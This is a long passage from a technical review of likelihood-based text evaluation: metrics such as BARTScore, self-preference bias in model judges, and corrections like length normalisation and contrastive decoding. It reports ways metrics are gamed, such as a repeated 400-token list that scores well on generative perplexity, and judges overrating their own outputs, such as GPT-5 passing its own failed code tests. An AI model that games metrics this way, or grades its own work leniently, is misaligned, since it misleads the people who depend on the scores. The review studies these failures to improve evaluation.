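The tuned version's most impressive result was on 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence. It scored the correct sentence higher 83.6% of the time, almost matching the human figure of 83.9%. But in another factuality test, on very short summaries, its correlation with human judgments was only 0.18.

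For translation into English, the best version's average correlation of 0.337 matched that of COMET, a metric trained on human ratings. Part of that correlation came from adding the words "such as" to the text, which raised the German–English correlation from 0.205 to 0.238. Those words carry no information about quality, so the gain also shows how sensitive the score is to wording.

Fu, Ng and colleagues tested GPTScore with 19 models. On SummEval, adding instructions raised the average correlation with coherence ratings from 0.38 to 0.40 and with relevance ratings from 0.31 to 0.32. Naming the quality in the instructions helped only a little, which suggests that most of the score still came from general likelihood. The same study found that BARTScore did not transfer to dialogue. On one set of conversation ratings, its three versions had average correlations of 0.06, −0.09 and −0.14.

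Qin and colleagues used human ratings to correct the likelihood. They trained the model on pairs of translations of the same sentence to give the better-rated one a higher likelihood, with a larger margin when the ratings differed more. This raised the average correlation for translation from 0.333 to 0.360, compared with 0.316 for BARTScore and 0.354 for COMET. But the version trained on translation ratings did worse on summaries than the version without them. After such training, the score is also closer to a reward model's score than to an estimate of the text's probability.

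### Evaluators favour their own family

Yuan and colleagues saw an advantage in using the same kind of model to write and score text, because a better BART summariser could immediately serve as a better metric. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested whether such a metric would also favour its own model's summaries.

Twenty models, including versions of BART, T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3, each summarised 500 articles from each of two news collections. Each model then scored the summaries from all twenty, once with the article as the source and once with a human-written reference. Each evaluator's average scores were rescaled so that its highest-scoring summariser got 1 and its lowest got 0.

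Evaluators tended to give their highest scores to summaries from the model they were based on. The effect was strongest when the summariser and the evaluator also matched in size and fine-tuning, but it appeared across the T5 family, whose summaries generally scored higher with T5 evaluators than with the others. Differences in quality can't easily explain this, since all the evaluators scored the same summaries.

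The bias was much clearer without references, which the set-up may explain. Without a reference, the evaluator was given the same article and instruction as the summariser. When the two were the same model, the score was based on the same probabilities that had produced the summary. With a reference, the evaluator was given a different text, and many of the models were instructed to paraphrase instead of summarise.

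Because of the rescaling, the results show which summarisers an evaluator ranks near the top, but not how large its favouritism is compared with real differences in quality. Length may also explain part of the pattern, since most BARTScore and GPTScore evaluators gave longer summaries higher scores and some of the BART models wrote the longest ones.

The paper also compared the scores with experts' ratings of SummEval summaries. Without references, the correlations with relevance ranged from −0.17 to 0.43, depending on the evaluator. For coherence, a large BART model tuned on news summaries reached 0.17, compared with 0.45 in the 2021 test. The new comparison covered only a small sample of summaries from three kinds of model, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that a metric's accuracy depends heavily on which systems it compares.

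### A metric is also a generator

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that the problem is built into reference-free metrics, whether or not they use likelihood. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A translation model assigns a score to each possible translation of a sentence, and a search procedure looks for the one with the highest score.
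2. A reference-free metric also assigns a score to each possible translation of a sentence.
3. The metric can therefore serve as a translation model, and by definition no other system can beat its highest-scoring output.
4. Once developers compete on the metric, they are rewarded for imitating that output, even where a different translation would be better.

The metric Prism-src scores a translation by its per-token log-likelihood under a translation model. Deutsch and colleagues ran beam search with the same model to find translations that Prism-src would score highly. One German sentence is about a man who isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means a male cat, and the search produced "he has only one powerful cat". This scored −0.4, while the correct human translation scored −1.6. Those scores correspond to average token probabilities of about 67%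 and 20%.

All but one of the German-to-English systems in a 2019 competition scored higher on Prism-src than the human translations did. The translations found by beam search scored highest, but only average on BLEURT, a metric that compares translations with human references. Deutsch and colleagues did not have people rate the beam search translations, so the evidence that these were mediocre comes from other automatic metrics.

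Metrics that don't compute likelihood can also be optimised in this way. COMET-QE, for example, learns from human ratings of translations. Choosing the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score raised the German–English result to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competition entry. But COMET-QE was less biased than Prism-src against human translations, perhaps because its training data included ratings of them.

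In another test, Deutsch and colleagues treated each metric's preferred output as a human reference and measured how closely other systems' outputs resembled it. For translation, this similarity correlated with the systems' scores at an average of 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. That fits their argument, but good translations also tend to resemble one another, so a high correlation doesn't prove that the metrics rank systems wrongly. In 2021, Agrawal and colleagues had found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems higher than people did when the systems' outputs resembled its own.

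A metric does define a generator, as the argument says, but that alone isn't a defect, since a perfect judge of translation would define a perfect translator. The harm comes from the metric's errors, which optimisation exploits. A system that correctly writes "hangover" gets a lower score if the metric's model assigns a higher probability to "cat", and such losses matter more as the systems under test become better than the model behind the metric.

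Deutsch and colleagues therefore advise against using reference-free metrics to measure progress. They consider perplexity useful for understanding a model's behaviour, as long as lowering it is not the goal.

Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that a metric can become unreliable when the systems it grades also use it. They tested Umbrela, which prompts a language model to label how relevant a document is to a search query. They used its labels to reorder the search results of systems from a 2024 competition. Human assessments confirmed that the results improved, but Umbrela could no longer grade them reliably. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. Umbrela's ranking of two systems also differed from the human ranking in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering.

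Dietz and colleagues recommend keeping the evaluator's model out of the systems under test and checking its labels against human labels. When several models vote on a system, they recommend excluding the vote of any model related to that system. They warn that some bias may remain because different models share much of their training data.

### Perplexity as a grade for generated text

Perplexity is a fair way to compare how well models predict a fixed set of human texts, if the models divide the texts into the same tokens. With generative perplexity, the model under test instead writes the text, and another model scores it.

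Generative perplexity is now the standard measure for diffusion language models, which refine many positions in a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Researchers usually can't calculate the exact probability that such a model gives to a human text, so they score the model's samples with GPT-2-large. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (2026) uses generative perplexity as its main metric, and *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) and *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) also report it.

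Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, explain why reversing the roles matters. Per token,

log(generative perplexity) = KL(generator ‖ scorer) + entropy of the generator.

When models predict a fixed set of human texts, the entropy term depends only on those texts and is the same for every model. When a scorer rates generated text, the entropy term depends on the generator, which can get a better score just by becoming less varied. Lowering the entropy by 0.1 nats per token cuts the perplexity by about 10%, even if the generator's distribution is no closer to the scorer's.

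A likelihood-based metric gives its best score to a generator that always writes the scoring model's most likely text, as does a likelihood reward with no penalty. Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that an exact copy of the scoring model therefore scores worse, because its output is more varied.

Researchers often report token entropy as a safeguard. It measures how varied the tokens are within each sample, so it exposes text that repeats one word. To show that this check isn't enough, Franca and Tong built a generator that needs no training. It lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, starting with a comma and "the", and then repeats the list.

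| Text | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid, a diffusion model | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Repeated list of 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |

The list gets a better perplexity than Plaid and the highest entropy of the three, although it is meaningless and identical in every sample. MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones, correctly gives it a score near zero.

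Repetition probably explains most of the list's success. In a sample of 1,024 tokens, only the first 400 are new. If GPT-2 predicted the rest perfectly, the whole text would have a perplexity of 19.6 even if the first 400 tokens had a perplexity of about 2,000. The result also shows that a text can have a perplexity close to that of human writing without being human-like.

Pynadath and colleagues found that small changes in temperature could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models. Some of their settings gave token entropies outside the range they consider reasonable for human text, so the reversals look somewhat more alarming than they are. They recommend running each model at many temperatures and comparing perplexities at the same entropy. In their example, a model called Duo did best at the entropy of human text, while another, CANDI, did best at the perplexity of human text.

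That comparison is fairer, but it still assumes that token entropy reflects how varied a model's outputs are overall, which is false for the repeated list. Franca and Tong recommend reporting several metrics, including ones that compare generated texts with human texts and ones that measure variety across samples. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* already does part of this by reporting MAUVE alongside perplexity.

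Researchers also still use plain likelihood as a baseline for scoring summaries. In *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scored 1,600 SummEval summaries with Qwen2.5-7B, a much newer model than BART. Its likelihoods correlated with the human ratings at only 0.10 to 0.21. For relevance, the correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.31 when they prompted the same model for a rating and 0.33 when they combined the two scores. These results aren't directly comparable with BARTScore's, because the formula uses the summary's total log-likelihood and leaves out the article. One summary of a football match repeated the sentence "I thought it was a penalty" three times. Likelihood ranked it 1,513 places away from its position in the human ranking, while the prompted rating was only 15 places off.

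## Do model judges favour text they find easy to predict?

Several model judges rate text they find predictable more highly than people do. This explains only part of self-preference bias, which is a judge's tendency to overrate its own outputs relative to some independent measure of quality.

BARTScore scores a response by the probability of its words, but a prompted judge predicts a verdict, and its score doesn't include that probability. Likelihood could still affect the verdict, because the same network predicts both text and verdicts. Developers usually train judges on human preferences, which tend to favour likely text, and a judge may also use ease of reading as a shortcut for judging quality.

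A text's likelihood could affect a model judge's verdict, because the same network predicts both the text and the verdict. Developers usually train judges on human preferences, which tend to favour likely text, and a judge may also treat predictability as a sign of quality.

### Recognition or familiarity?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, propose that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and the other by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written.

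For any two of these models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%, so at least one of the two must have been biased, whichever wrote better summaries. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised this rate above 90% for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

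Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not simply made the summaries better. But it taught the models to pick their own summary when given two options, and they may have kept doing so when asked about quality instead. If so, the result is weak evidence about ordinary judges. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that a summary was its own correlated only moderately with its preference for that summary, at 0.41 on one set of articles and 0.37 on the other.

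Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a rival account in which judges favour text with low perplexity, and their own text usually has low perplexity. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two chatbots. These are the results for GPT-4 on pairs that included one of its own responses:

| People preferred | Pairs | GPT-4 chose its own | GPT-4 chose the other |
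|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's response | 1,960 | 1,852 | 108 |
| The other response | 278 | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. This difference gives it a bias score of 0.520, the highest of the eight judges tested. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see physical objects before listing some, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's response, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

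The score probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the pairs. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 95% of pairs, and each human vote goes to the better response 90% of the time. A judge that always picked the better response would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 32% of the votes against it, because most of the votes against it would be mistakes. Its bias score would be 0.67, even though it didn't favour its own text.

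Wataoka and colleagues couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they tested their explanation on six open models. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with people's. Four of the six favoured the more predictable response more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, those four chose a response about equally often whether or not they had written it. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also preferred predictable text more strongly than people did, but the dataset contained no responses by those models, so the tests couldn't measure self-preference.

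This is good evidence that some judges overvalue predictable text, but it doesn't establish why GPT-4 favoured its own responses. One of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, had a slightly negative self-preference score. A model whose responses usually lose can get a negative score for the same reason that a strong model gets a positive one.

### A score for likelihood bias

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, measure the effect of likelihood directly, whoever wrote the text. Their bias score is the rank correlation between two quantities:

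- the log-likelihood of a text, given the input it was written from
- the judge's rating minus the human rating, after putting both on the same scale.

A score above zero means the judge tends to overrate likely text and underrate unlikely text. Ohi and colleagues tested two judges on sentences written from structured data and on corrections of grammatical errors. To try to reduce the bias, they chose the eight training examples in which likelihood and the judge's error were most extreme in the same direction, and put them in the prompt with human ratings. The comparison prompt contained eight random examples.

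| Task | Judge | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Agreement with people, random | Agreement with people, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data to text | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Both judges showed a bias towards text they found easy to predict. The remedy nearly eliminated this bias in one case and reduced it slightly in the others, though none of the overall changes on the grammar task was statistically significant. The remedy also requires human ratings, and long texts leave little room in the prompt for eight examples.

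GPT-3.5's larger scores are less certain than Llama's, because the researchers had to substitute Llama's likelihoods for GPT-3.5's. Sentence length may also contribute to the measured bias. The researchers used total log-likelihood, which favours short sentences, and a short sentence may leave out some of the data. A judge that overlooks omissions would then overrate likely sentences even if it had no preference for predictable wording. That would fit the results for data coverage, where both judges showed a stronger bias than they did for fluency.

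### How much is just bad judging?

A model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it. If it votes for its own wrong answer half the time, it may only be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, check for this by changing the author:

1. They find a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
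2. They replace the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for that one.
3. They subtract the second probability from the first. Any excess is a preference for the judge's own answer over a similarly bad one.

These are some of their results:

| Judge | Test | Votes for own worse answer | Excess, in percentage points |
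|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

In a reproduction of four earlier studies, only 51% of the results remained statistically significant after this correction, which reduced measured self-preference by 89.6% on average.

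That average can mislead. The uncorrected figure counts every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%. When the excess left after the correction is negative, the reduction is more than 100%, which raises the average. Some judges, particularly bigger ones, still had a large excess, although the 20-point result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 questions.

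The correction also weakens the evidence for recognition. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment and found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries. These results depend on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse. Where a judge still favours its own answers after the correction, the method can't separate the effect of recognition from that of familiarity, because a judge's own answer is usually also the one it finds more predictable.

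### Comparing equally predictable text

If perplexity fully explains self-preference, a judge should treat its own text like any other text it finds equally predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with rubric grading, in which a judge decides whether a response meets each of several criteria. The paper's measure divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

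The most extreme result came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each criterion was a test that a program could run. GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code had failed, or 38.0%. For code by unrelated models the average was 1.9%, a ratio of 20. A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with similarly capable models, one at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still between 5 and 12.

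For each of nine open-weight judges, they sorted all the outputs into quarters by the judge's perplexity. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval. The LiveCodeBench result is evidence that perplexity doesn't explain everything. But perplexity can vary widely within a quarter, and the judge's own text may still be the most predictable text in it. The judges' own outputs rarely fell in the other three quarters, so those can't settle the question.

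Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for a judge's own outputs that it identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. These results support the recognition account, but a judge may also be more willing to claim code that looks correct to it, which would produce the same pattern even if recognition had no effect on the verdict.

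### What if the judge is told who wrote it?

Authorship labels make a cleaner test because the text can stay the same. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story ideas from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models then rated the sets on a seven-point scale. No model had written any of the sentences, so none could recognise its own prose.

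Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other models' sets. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for set quality and judge strictness, the advantage was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

They then labelled sets as "your own selection" or the work of another language model. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the other label, and the effect was about the same whether the label was true or false. Six judges raised their scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. In a second experiment, with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

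Perplexity can't explain why the same text gets a different score, so a claim about authorship in the prompt can bias a judge independently of familiarity. But the experiment doesn't show that judges recognise unlabelled text. Chae and colleagues also argue that the blind result counts against the familiarity account, because each model's choices should be familiar to it. That argument is weaker because they didn't measure perplexity and every set used sentences from the same list.

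### Do judges favour related models?

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that model judges favour familiar text. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses to 194 prompts, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge rated its own outputs, so the study measures favouritism towards related models.

Qwen's judge gave Qwen's responses far more support than it gave the others, but so did the other judges, because Qwen's responses were good. To separate bias from quality, we need to compare how different judges rate the same responses. Qwen's responses got 62.0% of the support from Qwen's judge and 54.4% on average from the other judges, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. All four families showed such a gap, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adjusting for blind human ratings on a subset of the pairs did not reduce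 the effect.

Awuni and colleagues also recorded the likelihood of the first 400 characters of each response under each judge. The average token was about twice as probable if the response came from the judge's own family. With controls for quality, style and length, coming from the judge's family raised a response's odds of winning by about 35%. Once they also controlled for the difference in likelihood, the increase was 12%. The underlying coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

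The 61% compares coefficients from two models, so it neither measures a causal effect nor sets an upper limit on one. A judge trained similarly to the model that wrote a response could assign the response high probability and also approve of its content, without one causing the other. To test whether predictability itself affects the judge's verdict, researchers would have to change how predictable a response is without changing its quality.

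### Does training make judges prefer predictable writing?

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asked whether the post-training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. If so, a developer who used the model as a judge would reward the loss of diversity that post-training already causes.

The researchers tested a version from each stage of training for two families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version wrote 20 short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured surprise as a story's negative per-token log-likelihood, given its prompt. They estimated how a difference in surprise changed the probability of a story being picked as better, controlling for length.

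The last column below converts their estimates into percentage points for an average pair. A positive number means the judge tended to favour the more predictable story.

| Version | Surprise of its stories, compared with base | Lean as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | | +2.3 |
| OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | +1.9 |
| OLMo-2, preference training | −7.0% | +2.6 |
| OLMo-2, final | −7.7% | +2.8 |
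| Zephyr, base | | −0.8 |
| Zephyr, supervised fine-tuning | −24.9% | −0.8 |
| Zephyr, preference training (final) | −24.0% | −2.5 |

For the middle column, the other family's base model scored the stories for surprise, so no model scored its own writing. For the last column, the base model of the story's own family scored them, including some it had written. Both families became more predictable writers, especially Zephyr, but they barely changed as judges. The largest estimated move towards predictable stories was about half a percentage point. Zephyr's final version moved slightly away from predictable stories in the table, but slightly towards them when the base model of the judge's family scored the surprise.

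With only ten prompts, the true change could be somewhat larger. The upper 95% bound on the shift towards predictable stories was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in surprise. OLMo-2's original lean could therefore have doubled without the experiment detecting it. These bounds may also be too low, because the method used to calculate them can understate uncertainty with so few prompts.

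Training had clearer effects on other aspects of the models' judgements. When asked which of two stories was "more creative", OLMo-2's final version changed its choice more often than the base version did when the stories swapped places. Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose a story with its words shuffled over the original 87% of the time. When asked which was "better", every version chose the original at least 88% of the time, so the main results use that question.

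The study has other limits besides its small models and few prompts. Each pair contained stories from different stages of training, so a preference for predictable text is hard to separate from a preference for stories from later stages. The 220-token limit may have cut many stories short. No people rated the main set. Judges saw only the other model family's stories, so the results don't measure self-preference.

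Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make better pairs, using stories from one model that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its writing less predictable. Raising the temperature did, but some of the stories contradicted themselves. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that also prefers the more predictable story may be right about its quality, so the researchers did not run any judges on these pairs.

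### How much is familiarity, and what helps?

Real quality and judge error probably account for most of judges' raw tendency to choose their own answers. GPT-4's responses usually deserved to win on Chatbot Arena, and about half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues checked disappeared once they allowed for judge error. No study measures quality, judge error, familiarity and recognition on the same set of judgments, so their shares of the effect can't be added up.

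Familiarity plausibly explains much of what remains. In Awuni and colleagues' study, it statistically accounts for at most about three-fifths of the favouritism towards related models, and its causal share could be smaller. The LiveCodeBench results suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. Recognition clearly affects judgements when a prompt names the author, but the evidence that judges act on it without a label is mostly correlational.

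The simplest safeguard is to remove authorship labels, including in systems where a model revises its own work. When a program can check an answer, developers should run the check instead of asking a judge to predict its result. For other tasks, they can use judges unrelated to the models under test, or a panel of judges from several model families.

Using a panel of judges reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the experiments by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of judges from five families cut GPT-5's self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.15 to 4.18, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. The judges often made the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct. More reasoning didn't reduce the bias. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate at low, medium or high reasoning effort than at its default setting, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

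Showing each pair in both orders is also essential. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts changed when the responses were swapped. A judge with a stable preference and random errors would change its verdict at most half the time, so some of the judges must have been influenced by position. Averaging the two orders cancels that effect, but it also hides any real preference in the pairs where the verdict changed.

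Developers can record each response's per-token log-likelihood under the judge and check whether the judge rates more likely responses higher than people do. If it does, they can try correcting it with examples, as Ohi and colleagues did. They should also test whether the judge prefers a normal text to a scrambled copy, using the same wording as the real evaluation, because some judges failed this test when "better" was changed to "more creative".

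## Which corrections to a likelihood score work?

Every correction removes one fault from a likelihood score but leaves others. Likelihood is most reliable for filtering out implausible text before using another score to choose from the rest.

### Dividing by length

The usual correction for length divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens T raised to a power a:

score = log p(y | x) / Tᵃ

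Setting a = 0 gives the total, and setting a = 1 gives the per-token average. In the table, the figures for the two translations are those Shi and colleagues reported for a German-to-English model, and the two answers are invented.

| Text | Tokens | Total | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 1 | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| Correct translation | 23 | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| Ordinary answer | 30 | −60 | −2.0 |
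| The same answer, then a loop | 300 | −73.5 | −0.25 |

Ranking by total log-probability picks the empty translation. Dividing the total by length corrects this, but it also picks the answer with the loop, because the 270 repeated tokens, at −0.05 each, raise the average above that of the 30 original tokens. Comparing only texts of equal length avoids both errors, but somebody has to choose the length.

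The average log-probability favours long text even when nothing repeats, because later tokens are easier to predict. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that after the twentieth token, this average rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, still varied with answer length after they were divided by the number of bytes.

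This bias can do damage when developers use likelihood to choose training data. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, collected 20 solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems and kept the five per problem with the highest per-token log-likelihood. This favoured solutions with long steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because it sets the direction of the reasoning, and a long step averages that token's low score over more tokens. One eight-token step beginning "But again" had an average log-likelihood of −2.15 per token, while a 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41.

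A four-billion-parameter model trained on solutions selected by average likelihood scored 59.4% on MATH500. Leaving the first token of each step out of the average raised the score to 77.8%, and using a regression to adjust for the share of first tokens raised it to 80.0%. But when Wang and colleagues used the same adjusted score to choose the least likely solutions, the model still reached 77.4%, so most of the gain came from removing the bias rather than from preferring likely text. Likelihood still carried some information, because the most likely solutions beat the least likely in all 16 combinations of model and test.

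Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found a similar problem in systems that recommend products by generating their titles. Ranking by total log-likelihood favoured short titles, while dividing that total by the number of tokens favoured long ones. After the first few words of a long title, only one product in the catalogue may still match, so the remaining tokens are almost certain, which raises the average. LBR replaces the token count with a count of binary choices, so a token picked from 1,024 possibilities counts as 10 and a token with no alternative counts as 0. Together with a change to how the model reads the user's history, this improved ranking accuracy by 16.8% on average. The correction needs a fixed catalogue, which open-ended writing doesn't have.

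### Subtracting how common a reply is

Dividing log-likelihood by length doesn't help against stock replies, because their likelihood per token is also high. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles and ranked its replies by per-token log-likelihood. For "what is your name?", the top reply was "I don't know." at −0.91, while "My name is Robert." scored −1.55. "I don't know." also came first for "How old are you?" and "What are you doing?"

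Their correction subtracts the reply's likelihood without the prompt:

score = log p(y | x) − λ log p(y)

With λ = 1 this is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the prompt raises the reply's probability. An invented example shows why the size of λ matters:

| Reply | Log-likelihood with the prompt | Log-likelihood without it | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
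| Generic | −4 | −5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Specific | −9 | −18 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | −60 | −75 | −22.5 | 15 |

Plain likelihood ranks the generic reply first. Full subtraction ranks the gibberish first, because the prompt makes it about three million times as likely, though still very unlikely. Half subtraction ranks the specific reply first, as does any λ between about 0.39 and 0.89 with these numbers, but the range will differ from prompt to prompt.

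Li, Galley and colleagues expected any λ below 1 to keep ungrammatical replies out, but in practice some still got through. They therefore applied the subtraction only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. They also tried a second version based on Bayes' rule, which gives the same ranking in theory:

score = (1 − λ) log p(y | x) + λ log p(x | y)

The last term measures how easily a model could guess the prompt from the reply, so "I don't know" scores badly. It requires a finished reply, so the researchers first generated likely replies and then reranked them.

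On Twitter conversations, reranking raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and more than doubled the variety of word pairs. On film dialogue, it raised BLEU only from 1.28 to 1.44, while direct subtraction reached 1.74, probably because the lists that reranking chose from contained little except dull replies. People slightly preferred the reranked Twitter replies to the ordinary model's, but they had been instructed to favour specific replies over generic ones, so this is weak evidence that the replies were better in other ways.

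### Subtracting a weaker model's likelihood

Contrastive decoding compares two models instead. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, score each possible next token by

log p_large(token) − log p_small(token).

Small models are more prone to loops and vague text, so the subtraction should remove the faults the large model shares with them. In one example, the large model's most likely tokens repeated "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" from the earlier text. It gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1, but the subtraction strongly favoured it. If the second model is the same as the first but isn't given the prompt, the score is again the pointwise mutual information.

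It also overrates gibberish in the same way. The highest-scoring token in that example was "NetMessage", which had a probability of three in a billion under the large model and was tens of thousands of times less likely under the small one. The score also underrates easy tokens. After "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was close to zero and worse tokens scored higher. Contrastive decoding therefore considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as likely as the large model's top choice. This excludes "NetMessage" and leaves the ending of "unicorn" as the only candidate after "unic".

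With this filter, raters judging coherence chose contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling. Some of that advantage may come from the search and the filter rather than the subtraction, since nucleus sampling picks tokens at random and greedy search also scored well on an automatic measure of coherence. The subtraction did reduce repetition, because the text was much more varied than text from other search methods.

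Contrasting two models helps only if they differ enough. *LightReasoner* (2025) uses such contrasts to fine-tune a model for mathematics. Pairing a specialist with a general model of the same size improved results by 12.1% on average, but pairing it with a stronger specialist gave negligible gains or made it worse.

Tests on models that describe images are less favourable. These methods run the same model twice, once normally and once with a handicap such as a noisy image, and subtract part of the second result from the first. An object that the model would mention whatever the image shows should remain likely despite the noise, so the subtraction should remove it. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that it mostly didn't. On questions about whether an object was present, the noisy-image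 method lowered a wrong "yes" more than a correct one only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Two other methods did so 64% and 69% of the time, but one of them made "yes" more likely on average even when the object was absent.

When Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with random noise, caption scores stayed the same or improved. Most of the original gain on this task came from the likelihood filter, which favours likely tokens and so makes sampling behave more like greedy search. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had also attributed nearly all the gains to the filter.

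A more successful recent method compares a model's likelihoods before and after post-training. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, generated responses by favouring tokens that post-training had made more likely, then trained other models on them. Across nine pairings of teacher and student, the students' average win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test scored by a model judge, was 61.3%, compared with 56.2% after training on ordinary responses. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 5.1 points to 3.4. A model judge rated the two sets of training responses about equally, so the method seems to have made the responses more useful for training without making them better answers.

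### The log ratio in preference training

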